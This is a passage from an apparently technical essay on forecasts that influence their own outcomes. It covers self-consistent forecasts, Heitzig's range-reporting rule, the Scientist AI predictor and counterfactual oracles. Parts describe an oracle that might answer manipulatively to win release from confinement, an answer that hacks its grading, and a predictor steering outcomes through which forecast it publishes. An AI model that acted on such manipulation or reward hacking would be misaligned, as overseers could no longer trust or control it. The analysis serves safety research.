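The lower and middle forecasts move towards each other as the error grows, meet at 0.4 when it reaches 0.10, and disappear beyond that. With an overestimate of 0.11, the list contains only 1. Developers would read that an agreement is certain, even though its real probability after publication is 0.9 and three other forecasts would have been accurate. An underestimate of the same size would leave only 0 on the list.

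Smaller errors can do this when the curve runs close to the diagonal. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* has an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction curve is g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. Between 0.6 and 0.9 the curve is never more than about 0.022 above the diagonal. An error of 2.3 percentage points is small for an estimate of how the public would react to news it hasn't seen, but if the AI underestimated the chance of a run by that much at every forecast, both of the higher self-consistent forecasts would disappear, leaving a single reassuring entry of about 0.07.

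A designer could allow for this by listing every number at which the estimated curve is within some tolerance of the diagonal. With a tolerance of 0.03, the training-run list becomes three bands: 0.14 to 0.26, 0.47 to 0.53 and 0.74 to 0.86. The band around the unstable forecast is the narrowest because the vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal grows twice as fast there as around the other two. An unstable forecast can therefore be the easiest to locate, since stability only describes what happens under re-forecasting.

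### When the list is endless or empty

Some questions have a whole interval of self-consistent forecasts. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a marker on a line moves one place left or right at each step. The probability that it moves right equals the system's forecast, except that this probability can't go below 1/4 or above 3/4. Every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is then correct if published. Over 100 steps, the system could move the marker an average of 50 places to the right by always publishing 3/4, or 50 places to the left by always publishing 1/4, and its forecasts would be correct either way.

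The slope here is 1, so the formula d/(1 − s) would divide by zero, and a small error in the estimated curve can change the whole list. A grid search on the true curve finds 51 self-consistent values, from 0.25 to 0.75. If the Predictor overestimates the curve by 0.01, the search finds only 0.76, and if it underestimates the curve by 0.01, the search finds only 0.24. The search needs a tolerance in cases like this.

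The list can also be empty. In an example from Perdomo, the outcome's probability is 0.01 above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5 and 0.01 below it for higher ones. No single number is self-consistent, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average. Randomizing wouldn't help with the threshold policy described earlier, under which the probability of signing is 0.9 after any forecast below 0.5 and 0.2 after any other. Some random mixture of 0.49 and 0.50 would match the outcome on average, but whichever number came up would be wrong by at least 30 points. In Bengio and colleagues' fallback, the Scaffold releases a forecast that is as close as possible to self-consistent. Here that is 0.50, although the probability of signing would then be 0.2. It would be better to report that no self-consistent forecast exists.

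### Three ways to publish the result

A bare list of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 is the shortest report, but also the easiest to misread. Many readers would probably take 0.5 as the sensible middle estimate, even though it is unstable and a small disturbance would upset it. Choosing a single forecast by a neutral-sounding rule can also lead to 0.5. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a choice between self-consistent predictions could ignore the consequences, for example by picking the one that commits the least about the future. The most natural reading is that this means the forecast nearest to even odds, which is 0.5 in this example.

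Marking each entry as stable or unstable corrects the misreading with almost no extra work. Developers would see that expectations could settle at 0.2 or 0.8, and that 0.5 is the tipping point between them. Companies that want the agreement and companies that want it to fail would both learn that its supporters have to persuade the others that the chances are better than even.

Publishing the whole curve gives readers the most information. They could see that the jump from pessimism to optimism happens between 0.4 and 0.6, and that an error of 0.10 would be enough to remove two of the entries. They could also look up what would happen if a newspaper reported some other number. But few people would study 101 conditional probabilities. Most would presumably rely on a summary, and whoever wrote it would choose the headline number.

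The list and the curve share a weakness. Each point on the curve describes what would happen if the system published a single number, but the system is publishing a list or the whole curve instead.

### Readers react to the whole list

Suppose the Scaffold leaves out the unstable forecast and publishes 0.2 and 0.8. Developers who have no reason to favour either might act on the average, 0.5. The probability of signing would then be g(0.5) = 0.5, so both published forecasts would be wrong, even though either would have been correct if published alone.

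Developers might also react in ways other than averaging. If they took the two numbers as a sign that the system had no idea and ignored them, the probability would be 0.35. If they read the list as a polite refusal, it might be 0.30. If half of them acted on 0.2 and half on 0.8, it might be around 0.5, or lower if the agreement needed everybody to sign. None of these probabilities is on the list either. In the example, g always rises with the forecast, so the probability is exactly 0.2 only if developers act as if the forecast were 0.2, and the same goes for 0.8. One of the listed forecasts will be right only if developers all settle on the same one, and the list doesn't help them do that.

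Restoring the unstable forecast makes the average of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 a listed forecast, 0.5, but only because the invented numbers are symmetric. In the bank-run example, the complete list is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, with an average of about 0.533. If readers acted on that average, the probability of a run would be about 0.517, which isn't listed. Adding 0.517 to the list changes the average to 0.529 and the probability to about 0.512, which isn't listed either.

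Heitzig avoids this mistake by treating the reaction to a set of forecasts as a separate quantity, f(C), the probability of the event if the system reports the set C. At a minimum, f(C) should be in C. Before releasing any list, the Scaffold should check this with one more query, about the probability of the event if it published that list. If the list fails, the Scaffold can't try all the others, because 101 grid values can form about 2.5 × 10³⁰ different sets.

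Another repair is to report every probability that any answer could bring about. Heitzig rejects this because the set is usually too wide to be useful and because announcing it generally changes which probabilities can come about. In the training-run example, single forecasts can produce any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. But only a forecast of 0 produces 0.1, and readers given the range 0.1 to 0.9 have no reason to act on 0. If they act on a number within the range, they can only bring about probabilities from g(0.1) = 0.15 to g(0.9) = 0.85, so the reported range includes probabilities that can no longer come about. Heitzig instead uses lattice theory to find a set containing exactly the probabilities readers can bring about by acting on it.

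## Reporting a range chosen by a fixed rule

Many ranges can come true, just as several single forecasts can, so a predictor that publishes a range must still choose which one. Heitzig proposes a mathematical rule for choosing. If the rule works as intended, each question has exactly one permitted report. He offers it as an alternative to forecasts that assume the answer is ignored, which he thinks become irrelevant as soon as somebody hears them.

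The rule depends on how people react to a range. Suppose developers in the training-run example act on the midpoint. Publishing the range [0.2, 0.4] then has the same effect as publishing 0.3. The probability of an agreement becomes g(0.3) = 0.25.

### Why it isn't enough for the outcome to fall inside the range

The obvious test, whether the resulting probability f(C) lies in the published set C, accepts far too many reports. The range [0.2, 0.4] passes because it contains the resulting probability, 0.25. The range [0, 1] always passes but is useless. The single values 0.2 and 0.8 each pass too, so the predictor still has to choose between them. In Heitzig's startup example, publishing the set {0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9} might give the startup a 50 per cent chance, so that set would pass, but so would 0.1 alone or 0.9 alone.

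The test gives the predictor more influence over the outcome. If it publishes [0, 0.133], developers act on about 0.067 and the probability of signing becomes 0.133, the top of the range. If it publishes [0.867, 1], the probability becomes 0.867. The predictor can therefore shift the probability by about 0.73, up from 0.6 when it had to publish a single self-consistent forecast.

### Strong self-consistency

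Heitzig's stricter condition, strong self-consistency, looks at every report that could be made out of parts of the published one. A set C meets the condition if it is exactly the set of probabilities that those smaller reports would produce:

- C = the closure of { f(C′) : C′ is a closed subset of C }

A closed set, such as [0.2, 0.4], contains all its boundary points, and taking the closure of a set adds any that are missing. The subsets include C itself, so a set that meets the stricter condition also passes the obvious test. They also include the empty set, which is a report with no numbers. Heitzig suggests reading that as a refusal to answer, which makes f(∅) the refusal baseline, 0.30 in the training-run example.

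The condition excludes reports that are too wide or incomplete. The range [0, 1] is too wide, because developers who act on a midpoint between 0 and 1 can only bring about probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. The pair {0.2, 0.8} is incomplete, because it contains neither 0.5, the probability its midpoint produces, nor 0.30, the probability a refusal produces.

The parts of a report matter in practice because a newspaper might quote only the top of a range, and a company that dislikes the agreement might remember only the bottom. If people who see part of the range behave as though the system had published only that part, the resulting probability is still somewhere in the range. This assumption is idealised, since f(C′) is the probability after the system itself reports C′, and developers who know that a longer report exists may react differently to an excerpt.

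### Why a smallest report always exists

F(C) denotes the set of reactions to all closed subsets of C, together with that set's boundary points. A strongly self-consistent report is a set C with F(C) = C. It is again a fixed point, but of a map from sets to sets.

Enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), because the larger set still has all the subsets of the smaller one. This makes F order-preserving, or isotone, so by the Knaster–Tarski theorem it leaves at least one set unchanged. The theorem also guarantees a smallest unchanged set, which lies inside all the others, and a largest, which contains them all.

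The theorem requires the permitted sets to form a complete lattice, meaning that any group of them has a largest permitted set contained in every member and a smallest permitted set containing every member. The closed subsets of [0, 1] qualify. The largest such set is the group's intersection, and the smallest is its union with any missing boundary points added.

To prove this, consider all the closed sets C that contain every reaction to their own subsets, which means that F(C) lies inside C. There is at least one, [0, 1], because every reaction is a probability. Let M be the overlap of all these sets. Since M lies inside each C, F(M) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. F(M) therefore lies inside M. Applying F again shows that F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is also one of these sets, and M must lie inside it. Since M and F(M) lie inside each other, F(M) = M. Every other strongly self-consistent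 set is also one of these sets, so M lies inside it too.

Heitzig proposes that the predictor publish M, the minimal report. M can't be empty, because the empty set is a subset of every report, so every strongly self-consistent report must contain the reaction to the empty set, which is the refusal baseline. If the definition excluded the empty set from the subsets it considers, the smallest solution would be an empty report. Including it means that the refusal baseline appears in every report, whether or not it is informative, and Heitzig leaves open whether that is desirable.

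For a question that isn't reflexive, the minimal report is a single number. For example, if the chance of rain in Montreal is 0.05 whatever the predictor reports, then F(C) is {0.05} for every C, so {0.05} is the only set that F leaves unchanged. The predictor can therefore apply the same rule to every question without first deciding which ones are reflexive.

The argument works even if people's reactions are discontinuous, which is unusual for results of this kind. Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, study machine-learning methods that repeatedly revise a credal set, and prove that the revision leaves some set unchanged if it is continuous and the space of outcomes is well behaved. They also show by example that there may be no such set without continuity. In one version of their example, a range moves up by 0.1 if its top is below 0.9 and down by 0.1 otherwise,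 so no range stays the same. That operation isn't order-preserving, because it moves the single number 0.85 to 0.95, but moves [0.8, 0.95], which contains 0.85, to [0.7, 0.85], which doesn't contain 0.95. F is order-preserving however abruptly people react, so it can't behave like this.

The rule can therefore answer questions that have no self-consistent single forecast. In the example of the government with a threshold of 0.5, the probability of signing is 0.9 after any forecast below 0.5 and 0.2 after any other forecast. If everybody acts on the report's midpoint and a refusal leaves the probability at 0.3, the minimal report is {0.2, 0.3, 0.9}. Its midpoint, 0.55, is above the threshold, so the probability becomes 0.2, which is in the set. Heitzig suggests that in such cases the width of the report measures how indeterminate the question is.

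Heitzig calls the rule unbiased because it compares sets only by whether one lies inside another, not by whether their numbers are high or low. With a rule that always publishes the lowest self-consistent forecast, the answer can depend on how the question is worded. A predictor following that rule would publish 0.2 when asked whether the developers will sign, and 0.2 again when asked whether they will fail to sign, which amounts to an 80 per cent chance of signing. Under Heitzig's rule, asking the opposite question replaces each probability in the report with one minus that probability, so the report's meaning doesn't change.

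### Restricting the report to ranges

A minimal report can be a set of scattered numbers, and finding it means checking an enormous number of subsets. Heitzig therefore also gives a version in which every report must be an interval, a range without gaps. Intervals also form a complete lattice, so a smallest solution still exists. In this version, a published range must run from the lowest to the highest value among the refusal baseline and the probabilities that any range inside it would produce.

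The answer becomes very simple under three conditions:

- Small changes to the published range cause only small changes in the probability.
- Publishing a higher single forecast never lowers the probability, so the reaction curve g is nondecreasing.
- There is no overshoot, which means that the probability after publishing [s, t] lies between g(s) and g(t).

Developers who act on the midpoint in the training-run example meet all three. With a as the refusal baseline, the operation on ranges is then:

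- F([s, t]) = [the smaller of a and g(s), the larger of a and g(t)]

To find the smallest range that this leaves unchanged, we only need to re-forecast repeatedly from the baseline. Starting at 0.30 gives 0.25, then 0.225, then 0.2125, and so on down towards 0.2. The minimal report covers all of these, so it is [0.2, 0.3]. In general, it runs from the refusal baseline to the self-consistent forecast that re-forecasting reaches from there.

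Two other ranges, [0.2, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.8], are also strongly self-consistent here. Both contain the smallest one, [0.2, 0.3], as the theorem implies.

When the predictor publishes [0.2, 0.3], developers act on 0.25 and the probability of signing becomes 0.225. The report is correct but somewhat lopsided. Even if developers looked only at its top end, the probability would rise only to 0.25. The numbers between 0.25 and 0.30 are included only because the report has to contain 0.30, the probability if the predictor had refused to answer, and a range can't have gaps. If reports didn't have to be intervals, the minimal report would contain 0.25 and 0.30 but nothing between them.

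The rule can also give a wider range than necessary. In the blackout warning, the refusal baseline is 10 per cent and the only self-consistent forecast is 6 per cent. If a forecast of p produces a probability of 0.09 − 0.5p, publishing 10 per cent would lower the risk to 4 per cent, so the minimal range has to include both and runs from 4 to 10 per cent. A grid operator would presumably find 6 per cent more useful, and the predictor could publish it without exercising any choice, since no other single forecast is self-consistent. The rule always gives one number when the answer has no influence, but when the answer has influence it may give a range even if only one forecast is self-consistent.

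### The even-handed version

The minimal report of [0.2, 0.3] does not show that an agreement could have an 80 per cent chance. Heitzig argues that the report should leave out such forecasts because people who start at the refusal baseline and revise their expectations step by step never reach them. A developer who wants the agreement might reply that the public needs to know about them for that very reason.

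His alternative is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the refusal baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that this set exists too. In the training-run question, the baseline and the single forecasts are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and the resulting set is [0.2, 0.8].

This version is even-handed because it doesn't leave out a self-consistent forecast just because silence would lead to a different outcome. But the reported range is much wider, and its effect is less predictable. If developers act on the midpoint of [0.2, 0.8], the resulting probability is 0.5, which is the tipping point. If they read the range slightly pessimistically and act on 0.45, the probability is 0.40, and if they act on 0.55, it is 0.60. With the minimal report, the probability ends up between 0.2 and 0.25 whichever value in the range they act on.

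### The startup example in full

Heitzig works through both versions for the startup whose self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The reaction curve rises smoothly from 0.05 after a forecast of 0 to 0.95 after a forecast of 1. For a set with midpoint m and width w, the probability of success is:

- f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

A wider reported range sways the founder less, so the resulting probability is closer to the refusal baseline of 0.4. Publishing all three self-consistent forecasts means m = 0.5 and w = 0.8, which gives a probability of about 0.41. None of the three forecasts matches that probability, so the complete list would be wrong.

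He then has a computer build the minimal report on a fine grid, starting from the empty set and adding reactions until nothing changes. The resulting report has many gaps. It contains the numbers from 0.10 to about 0.26 and then isolated points such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. A finer grid produces more gaps, so they aren't caused by the grid being too coarse. The report includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the baseline of 0.4 is below the unstable forecast of 0.8, and re-forecasting from the baseline leads downwards.

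The even-handed report is the unbroken range [0.10, 0.90]. Restricting the minimal report to intervals would also remove the gaps, giving [0.10, 0.40]. By the formula above, the startup has about a 22 per cent chance of success if the predictor publishes that range and a 41 per cent chance if it publishes the even-handed one. (It has a 90 per cent chance after a bare forecast of 0.9, which the founder would no doubt prefer.)

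A range from the baseline to the nearest stable forecast may not be strongly self-consistent. If the startup's baseline were 0.6, the nearest stable forecast would be 0.9, but re-forecasting from 0.6 would still lead down to 0.1, because 0.6 is below the unstable forecast. The range would be [0.6, 0.9], and publishing 0.6 alone would produce a probability of about 0.54, which is outside that range. Heitzig also objects that choosing the nearest forecast optimises for something outside the problem, which reintroduces the discretion his rule is supposed to remove.

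### What is left to choose

Heitzig describes publishing the result as "an act of observation rather than of discretion". That is a fair description of the predictor's part once the other choices, including the rule, have been made, because with only one permitted report per question the steering range is zero. But somebody has to make those choices, and Heitzig lists as an open question whether choosing the rule still allows some steering.

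In the training-run example, the refusal baseline is well below the tipping point of 0.5, so a small error in estimating it does little harm. If the baseline were 0.48, re-forecasting would lead down to 0.2, the minimal report would be [0.2, 0.48], and acting on its midpoint of 0.34 would bring the probability of an agreement to 0.27. If the baseline were 0.52, re-forecasting would lead up to 0.8, the report would be [0.52, 0.8], and acting on its midpoint of 0.66 would bring the probability to 0.73. A difference of 4 percentage points in the baseline would therefore change the probability of an agreement by 46 percentage points.

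| Version | Refusal baseline | Published range | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.225 |
| Minimal | 0.48 | 0.20 to 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Minimal | 0.50 | 0.50 only | 0.50 |
| Minimal | 0.52 | 0.52 to 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Minimal, ends rounded outwards to multiples of 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Even-handed | anything from 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.50 |

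A baseline of exactly 0.50 produces the most misleading report. The report is a single number, so it looks as precise as a forecast about something nobody can influence, even though the question is at its tipping point. The width of the range may be a good measure of indeterminacy when no single forecast is self-consistent, but here it would wrongly suggest that there is none.

The baseline also depends on the refusal policy. It moved from 0.30 towards 0.35 when the system refused by a published list of topics. Near the tipping point, an operator who wanted the agreement could get a very different report by changing the refusal policy, or just by explaining it differently, without changing the Predictor or the rule.

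One fix is to treat the baseline as uncertain and start from a range of baselines. Starting from 0.48 to 0.52 gives [0.2, 0.8], so readers can at least see that the outcome could go either way. But somebody has to decide how much uncertainty to allow, and a small change in that decision can greatly change the reported range. Starting from 0.40 to 0.49 gives [0.2, 0.49], while starting from 0.40 to 0.51 gives [0.2, 0.8].

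The even-handed version avoids this cliff, since any baseline from 0.2 to 0.8 gives the same report. But the choice between versions also has consequences. With the original baseline of 0.30, the minimal report gives the agreement a 22.5 per cent chance and the even-handed one gives it 50 per cent. Heitzig calls this a genuine modelling choice between minimality and even-handedness, and his theorems give no reason to prefer either.

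The choice of lattice can matter just as much. Suppose a designer decides that ranges should begin and end at multiples of 0.2, rounding outwards, because finer distinctions would look falsely precise. A baseline of 0.48 then becomes [0.4, 0.6]. Reactions to parts of that range run from 0.3 to 0.7, which round out to [0.2, 0.8], where the process stops. With multiples of 0.1, the process starts from the same baseline but stops at [0.2, 0.5]. Acting on the midpoints brings the probability of an agreement to 0.5 in the first case and 0.275 in the second, so the coarser rounding nearly doubles it.

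These choices still leave much less freedom than picking any number between 0.2 and 0.8 on every question. People can fix the version and the lattice once, in public, before they know which questions will come up. Heitzig's rule could then serve as one of the audited criteria that Bengio and colleagues require. The baseline is harder to fix in advance because it needs a new estimate for every question.

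### What it costs to compute

Without simplifying assumptions, the search for a minimal report grows very quickly. It starts with the empty set and adds the refusal baseline in the first round. Each later round adds the reaction to every subset of the numbers found so far. Over the first five rounds, the maximum size of the set is 1, 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536 numbers, and the sixth round would have to look at every subset of those 65,536. Heitzig proves that the process approaches the minimal report in the limit if reactions are continuous, but no computer could run it for many rounds in this form.

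Restricting the range to an interval cuts the number of candidates on a grid of 101 values from about 2.5 × 10³⁰ subsets to 5,151. If there is also no overshoot, the Scaffold only needs the reaction curve for single forecasts, which takes 101 queries, plus one query for the refusal baseline. That is hardly more than listing the self-consistent forecasts takes.

For questions with more than two outcomes, the report is a region instead of a range, and it can be harder to interpret. With three outcomes, re-forecasting can spiral around an equilibrium instead of moving straight towards it, and then the region doesn't simply connect the baseline to the point where expectations settle. Heitzig has results on when the even-handed report has a regular shape, but he doesn't know whether they also hold for these questions.

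He does show how to approximate such regions. The method only permits shapes whose straight sides come from a fixed, finite stock, and rounds every set outwards to the nearest permitted shape. The approximate report always contains the exact minimal one, and the search for it always finishes. The gap between the report and the reactions to its parts is at most 3d/k, where d is the number of probabilities needed to specify a forecast and k is the fineness of the stock. For three outcomes, d is 2, because two of the probabilities determine the third. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.06 then requires a k of 100, and the search is only guaranteed to finish within about 1.6 billion rounds.

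That is a worst case, and most searches would presumably stop far sooner. The larger difficulty is that each round must still find the extreme reactions among all the smaller reports inside the current one. Heitzig acknowledges that the finite number of shapes doesn't remove this difficulty, and that only further assumptions, such as no overshoot, reduce it. An earlier version of his paper has a method for many outcomes that needs less computation but only reports a minimum probability for each one. In simulations with three outcomes, the typical report covered about a fifth of all possible forecasts, and some covered nearly all of them.

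### Reactions to reports that are never made

To apply the rule, the predictor has to know how people would react to ranges it will never publish, a problem Heitzig lists as unsolved. Estimating the reaction curve for single forecasts was already difficult, even though people have published single forecasts about many things and seen what followed. No one has published ranges chosen by a rule like this one, so there are no past reactions to estimate from.

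The refusal baseline has the same problem, though less obviously. A system that answers every reflexive question with a range produces no evidence about what a refusal would do. The longer it runs, the more a refusal would surprise the developers who rely on it, and the less useful any earlier evidence would be.

Bengio and colleagues' design could support part of this. The Scaffold already queries the Predictor for the probability of a harm if the output is "noprediction", and the same query about the agreement would give the refusal baseline. But the design allows only two kinds of output, a single number or "noprediction". The Predictor would have to learn what happens after a range is published, and the toy situations in its training data would have to include published ranges.

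Heitzig sketches a system in which a neural network takes a question and a hypothetical range, and secretly predicts the event's probability if that range were published. A search algorithm uses these predictions to find the range to publish. For example, it could start at the refusal baseline, try random ranges inside the current one, and widen the current range to include each predicted probability until it stops growing. The system stores the prediction for the published range in encrypted memory and, once the outcome is known, trains the network according to how good that prediction was.

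Training therefore corrects only the network's predictions about ranges it has published. Its predictions about all the others help determine which range it publishes, but nothing tests them directly. The scheme also conflicts with consequence-invariant training, which lets developers use such outcomes only as ordinary records in a later training run, and not to choose between versions of the network.

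Some errors in the untested predictions would at least put the resulting probability outside the published range. In the original example, if the Predictor overestimates the whole reaction curve by 0.03, it publishes [0.26, 0.30], and the probability of signing becomes 0.24. A single yes-or-no outcome couldn't reveal the error, but a long record of similar questions might.

An error in the baseline can be undetectable even in principle. Suppose the true baseline is 0.48 but the Predictor estimates it at 0.52. It publishes [0.52, 0.8], developers act on the midpoint, and the probability of an agreement becomes 0.73, which is inside the range. An auditor could collect any number of such cases and the published ranges would still match the outcomes. The auditor could not tell from the record that the correct baseline would have led to a range of [0.2, 0.48] and a probability of 0.27.

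## Forecasts that assume the answer is ignored

To report a range, a predictor has to know how people would react to many reports it will never make. An if-ignored forecast (0.35 in the training-run example) seems to avoid this problem. It assumes the answer affects nobody, so there should be only one right number.

### Four meanings of "ignored"

The forecast depends on why the answer has no effect. People might read the answer and do nothing, or somebody might delete it before anyone reads it. Perhaps nobody asked the question, or there was no predictor to ask.

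A few more invented details show how much this matters. Suppose a government asked about the agreement in public, and developers took the question as a hint that it might legislate. Suppose also that some developers will turn to a more pessimistic forecaster if the predictor doesn't answer, and that the predictor's earlier forecasts about accidents persuaded several developers that they needed some kind of limit.

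| Assumption | What else changes | Probability of signing |
|---|---|---|
| People read the answer but nobody acts on it | Nothing | 0.35 |
| Somebody deletes the answer unread | Some developers consult the gloomier forecaster | 0.32 |
| Nobody asked the question | Developers get no hint of legislation | 0.27 |
| No such predictor exists | Developers never saw the accident forecasts either | 0.15 |

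In all four cases this particular answer influences nobody, yet the highest probability is more than twice the lowest. A reader therefore learns little from the label "if ignored" unless it also gives the reason the answer is ignored.

The first assumption is the most literal, but it describes a strange world. Developers who have relied on the predictor for years read its forecast on a question that matters enormously to them, and carry on as if they hadn't. A predictor that treats this as evidence will look for an explanation. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that developers ignore the answer because the talks have already collapsed, which would leave signing with a probability of 0.02. There is also a 1 in 2,000 chance that they ignore it for some innocent reason, which would leave the probability at 0.35. Given that they ignored it, the probability of signing is:

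- (0.001 × 0.02 + 0.0005 × 0.35) / 0.0015 = 0.13

The predictor is now mostly forecasting what happens after talks collapse.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the Scientist AI if-ignored questions, with the premise that somebody immediately deletes the answer or takes a fixed action to cancel its effects. They also identified the extreme version of this problem, in which the predictor is certain that people will act on its answer. A conditional probability is the probability that the event and the condition both happen, divided by the probability of the condition. The predictor would therefore have to divide zero by zero, and any number would satisfy the training objective. This would give it more freedom than choosing among three self-consistent forecasts. They proposed rejecting any query whose premise is impossible or extremely improbable, which could mean rejecting if-ignored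 questions when people trust the predictor most.

### Erasing answers at random

Another solution is to make sure that people sometimes really don't see the answer, for a reason unrelated to the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call their version of this a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle tries to get as much reward as possible and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it from confinement.

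The procedure has five steps:

1. The operators ask about something that an automatic system can measure later.
2. The oracle commits to an answer.
3. A random draw decides, with a small probability, to erase the answer.
4. If the draw doesn't erase it, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
5. If the draw does erase it, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

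The reward can be written as:

- R = I × S(F, o)

Here o is the answer, F is the measured outcome, and S is a proper scoring rule. I is 1 if the draw erased the answer and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing from a manipulative answer. An unread answer can't change F, so the best answer is the expected value of F given erasure.

This removes the incentive that made ordinary scoring fail. When the training-run predictor's score depended on its published forecast, it did best by publishing 0 or 1. Suppose that developers have no other forecaster to turn to, so that erasure leaves the probability of signing at 0.35. The expected squared error of an erased answer is then:

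- 0.35 × 0.65 + (o − 0.35)²

The first part is the same for every answer. The honest answer of 0.35 has an error of about 0.23, lower than the 0.65 for an answer of 1. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the first.

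Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the network's prediction was erased, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw the prediction, a company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The self-consistent prediction for that company was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. By the same formula, even a forecaster that perfectly predicted profits for the erased case would have an average squared error of about 19 on published predictions.

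The design needs questions whose outcomes can be measured after an erasure. If the operators ask whether a medical treatment works and the draw erases the answer, they still have to test the treatment. For the training-run agreement, they would have to keep the answer secret until the end of 2028 and would then get only one yes-or-no outcome. The oracle would have to learn from questions that resolve sooner, and that learning might not carry over. The operators would also lose some answers they wanted.

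*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the answer is erased only in the world model the system uses for planning, so people always receive it. But that leaves no real cases of erasure to check the answers against.

A predictor trained in some other way could still use the random draw as a premise. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests asking what would happen if a random number generator had produced the number that means "ignore the predictor's output". If people have committed to obeying the generator, this premise is unlikely but not strange, and it isn't evidence that talks have collapsed. However, the predictor must treat the number as truly random, and its operators can't guarantee that it will. If it assigns some probability to the draw being rigged, the "ignore" result becomes evidence about other events again.

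### A toy model of four designs

In 2019, Armstrong compared the counterfactual oracle with three other designs in a toy model. Each design forecasts a number between −5 and 5, and the average outcome depends on the forecast. The two self-consistent forecasts are −2, which is unstable, and 4, which is stable. The outcome has a standard deviation of 1 after a forecast of −2 and 4 after a forecast of 4. Armstrong also included a way to cheat by giving a forecast of 2.5 a perfect score whatever the outcome. This forecast represents an answer that hacks the grading or tricks the operators.

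The first design does not account for its own influence and forecasts the average of all past outcomes. Two others do account for their influence. They try each permitted answer many times, then keep using the one with the lowest error. The counterfactual oracle also forecasts an average, but only of the outcomes after erasures, which happen one time in ten. The figures for the first two designs come from 1,000 runs each.

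| Design | Final forecast | Average outcome if published | Expected squared error if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence (69.3% of runs) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Ignores its influence (30.7% of runs) | −5 | −8 | 9 |
| Knows its influence, 11 permitted answers (50.3% of runs) | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Knows its influence, 11 permitted answers (49.7% of runs) | −3 | −4 | 1 |
| Knows its influence, 101 permitted answers | 2.5 | 2.5, by cheating | 0 |
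| Counterfactual oracle | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The design with 101 permitted answers finds the cheat because its list includes 2.5, while the design with 11 permits only whole numbers. The cheat gives the counterfactual oracle no advantage because it doesn't work when the answer is erased.

A system that ignores its influence learns from outcomes that its own forecasts have already changed, so it doesn't give an if-ignored forecast. In most runs it drifts to the stable self-consistent forecast, just as repeated re-forecasting would. In the rest, each forecast lowers the next until they reach the limit of −5. Only the counterfactual oracle, of the four, gives the if-ignored forecast, which is 1. This is wrong as an ordinary forecast, because the average outcome is 2 when people read it.

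Even that depends on what the modeller chooses to replace an erased forecast with. In this model, erasure replaces the forecast with 0 rather than leaving people without one. The average outcome after a forecast of 0 is 1, so the oracle settles on 1. It would settle on 2 if the replacement were 1, and on 0 if the replacement were −1.

### Other predictors are still there

Erasing one answer doesn't achieve much if people can read another predictor's answer to the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is erased. The first oracle would predict this, so its forecast would describe what happens when people read the second one's answer.

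In a forum post about the different kinds of oracle, Rubi and Johannes show how the problem arises without any such mistake. They imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own forecast but takes into account that people will see the other's.

In the training-run example, suppose two companies each run a counterfactual oracle, and developers who can't see one forecast act on the other. If the second oracle forecasts b, the correct answer for the first is g(b), and vice versa. Both are correct if they give the same forecast of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Each has then correctly forecast what would happen if its own answer disappeared, but they again have to choose between self-consistent forecasts. If they start at 0.35 and keep responding to each other, their forecasts fall to 0.275, then 0.2375,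 approaching 0.2, but the scoring doesn't rule out 0.8.

The two companies could fix this by sharing one random draw that erases both answers together, which would bring both forecasts back to 0.35. But every widely believed predictor would have to join, including those of rivals and foreign governments. The draw would also have to cover rewordings, because operators who lose an answer they want will probably ask again in other words, as Rubi and Johannes point out. The Scientist AI programme hasn't solved this either, since Bengio and colleagues give their 2026 safety argument for a single Predictor and leave interactions between several to future work.

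### Which world without the predictor?

A designer could have the oracle assume that it doesn't exist, rather than only that its answer is ignored. Rubi and Johannes consider this premise. People in that world would still want their question answered, so they would have a reason to build another oracle. The real oracle therefore forecasts what happens once people consult the replacement. The replacement would reason the same way about its own replacement, and this chain can end at a self-consistent forecast even though there is only one real oracle.

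They conclude that the premise has to be that oracles are impossible to build. That prevents the chain, but it makes the forecast about a world very unlike this one. They suggest that such a world might still produce useful research on AI alignment, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. Nobody knows how to train for this premise, since no random draw can produce an example from a world where oracles are impossible. And because nobody can check the answers, training might favour imaginary worlds that are easy to predict over accurate ones.

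It is also unclear which predictions the premise should exclude. Automated trading systems make predictions and sometimes cause crashes, and human investors can inflate a bubble without machines. A premise that excluded all predictions would hardly describe a real economy.

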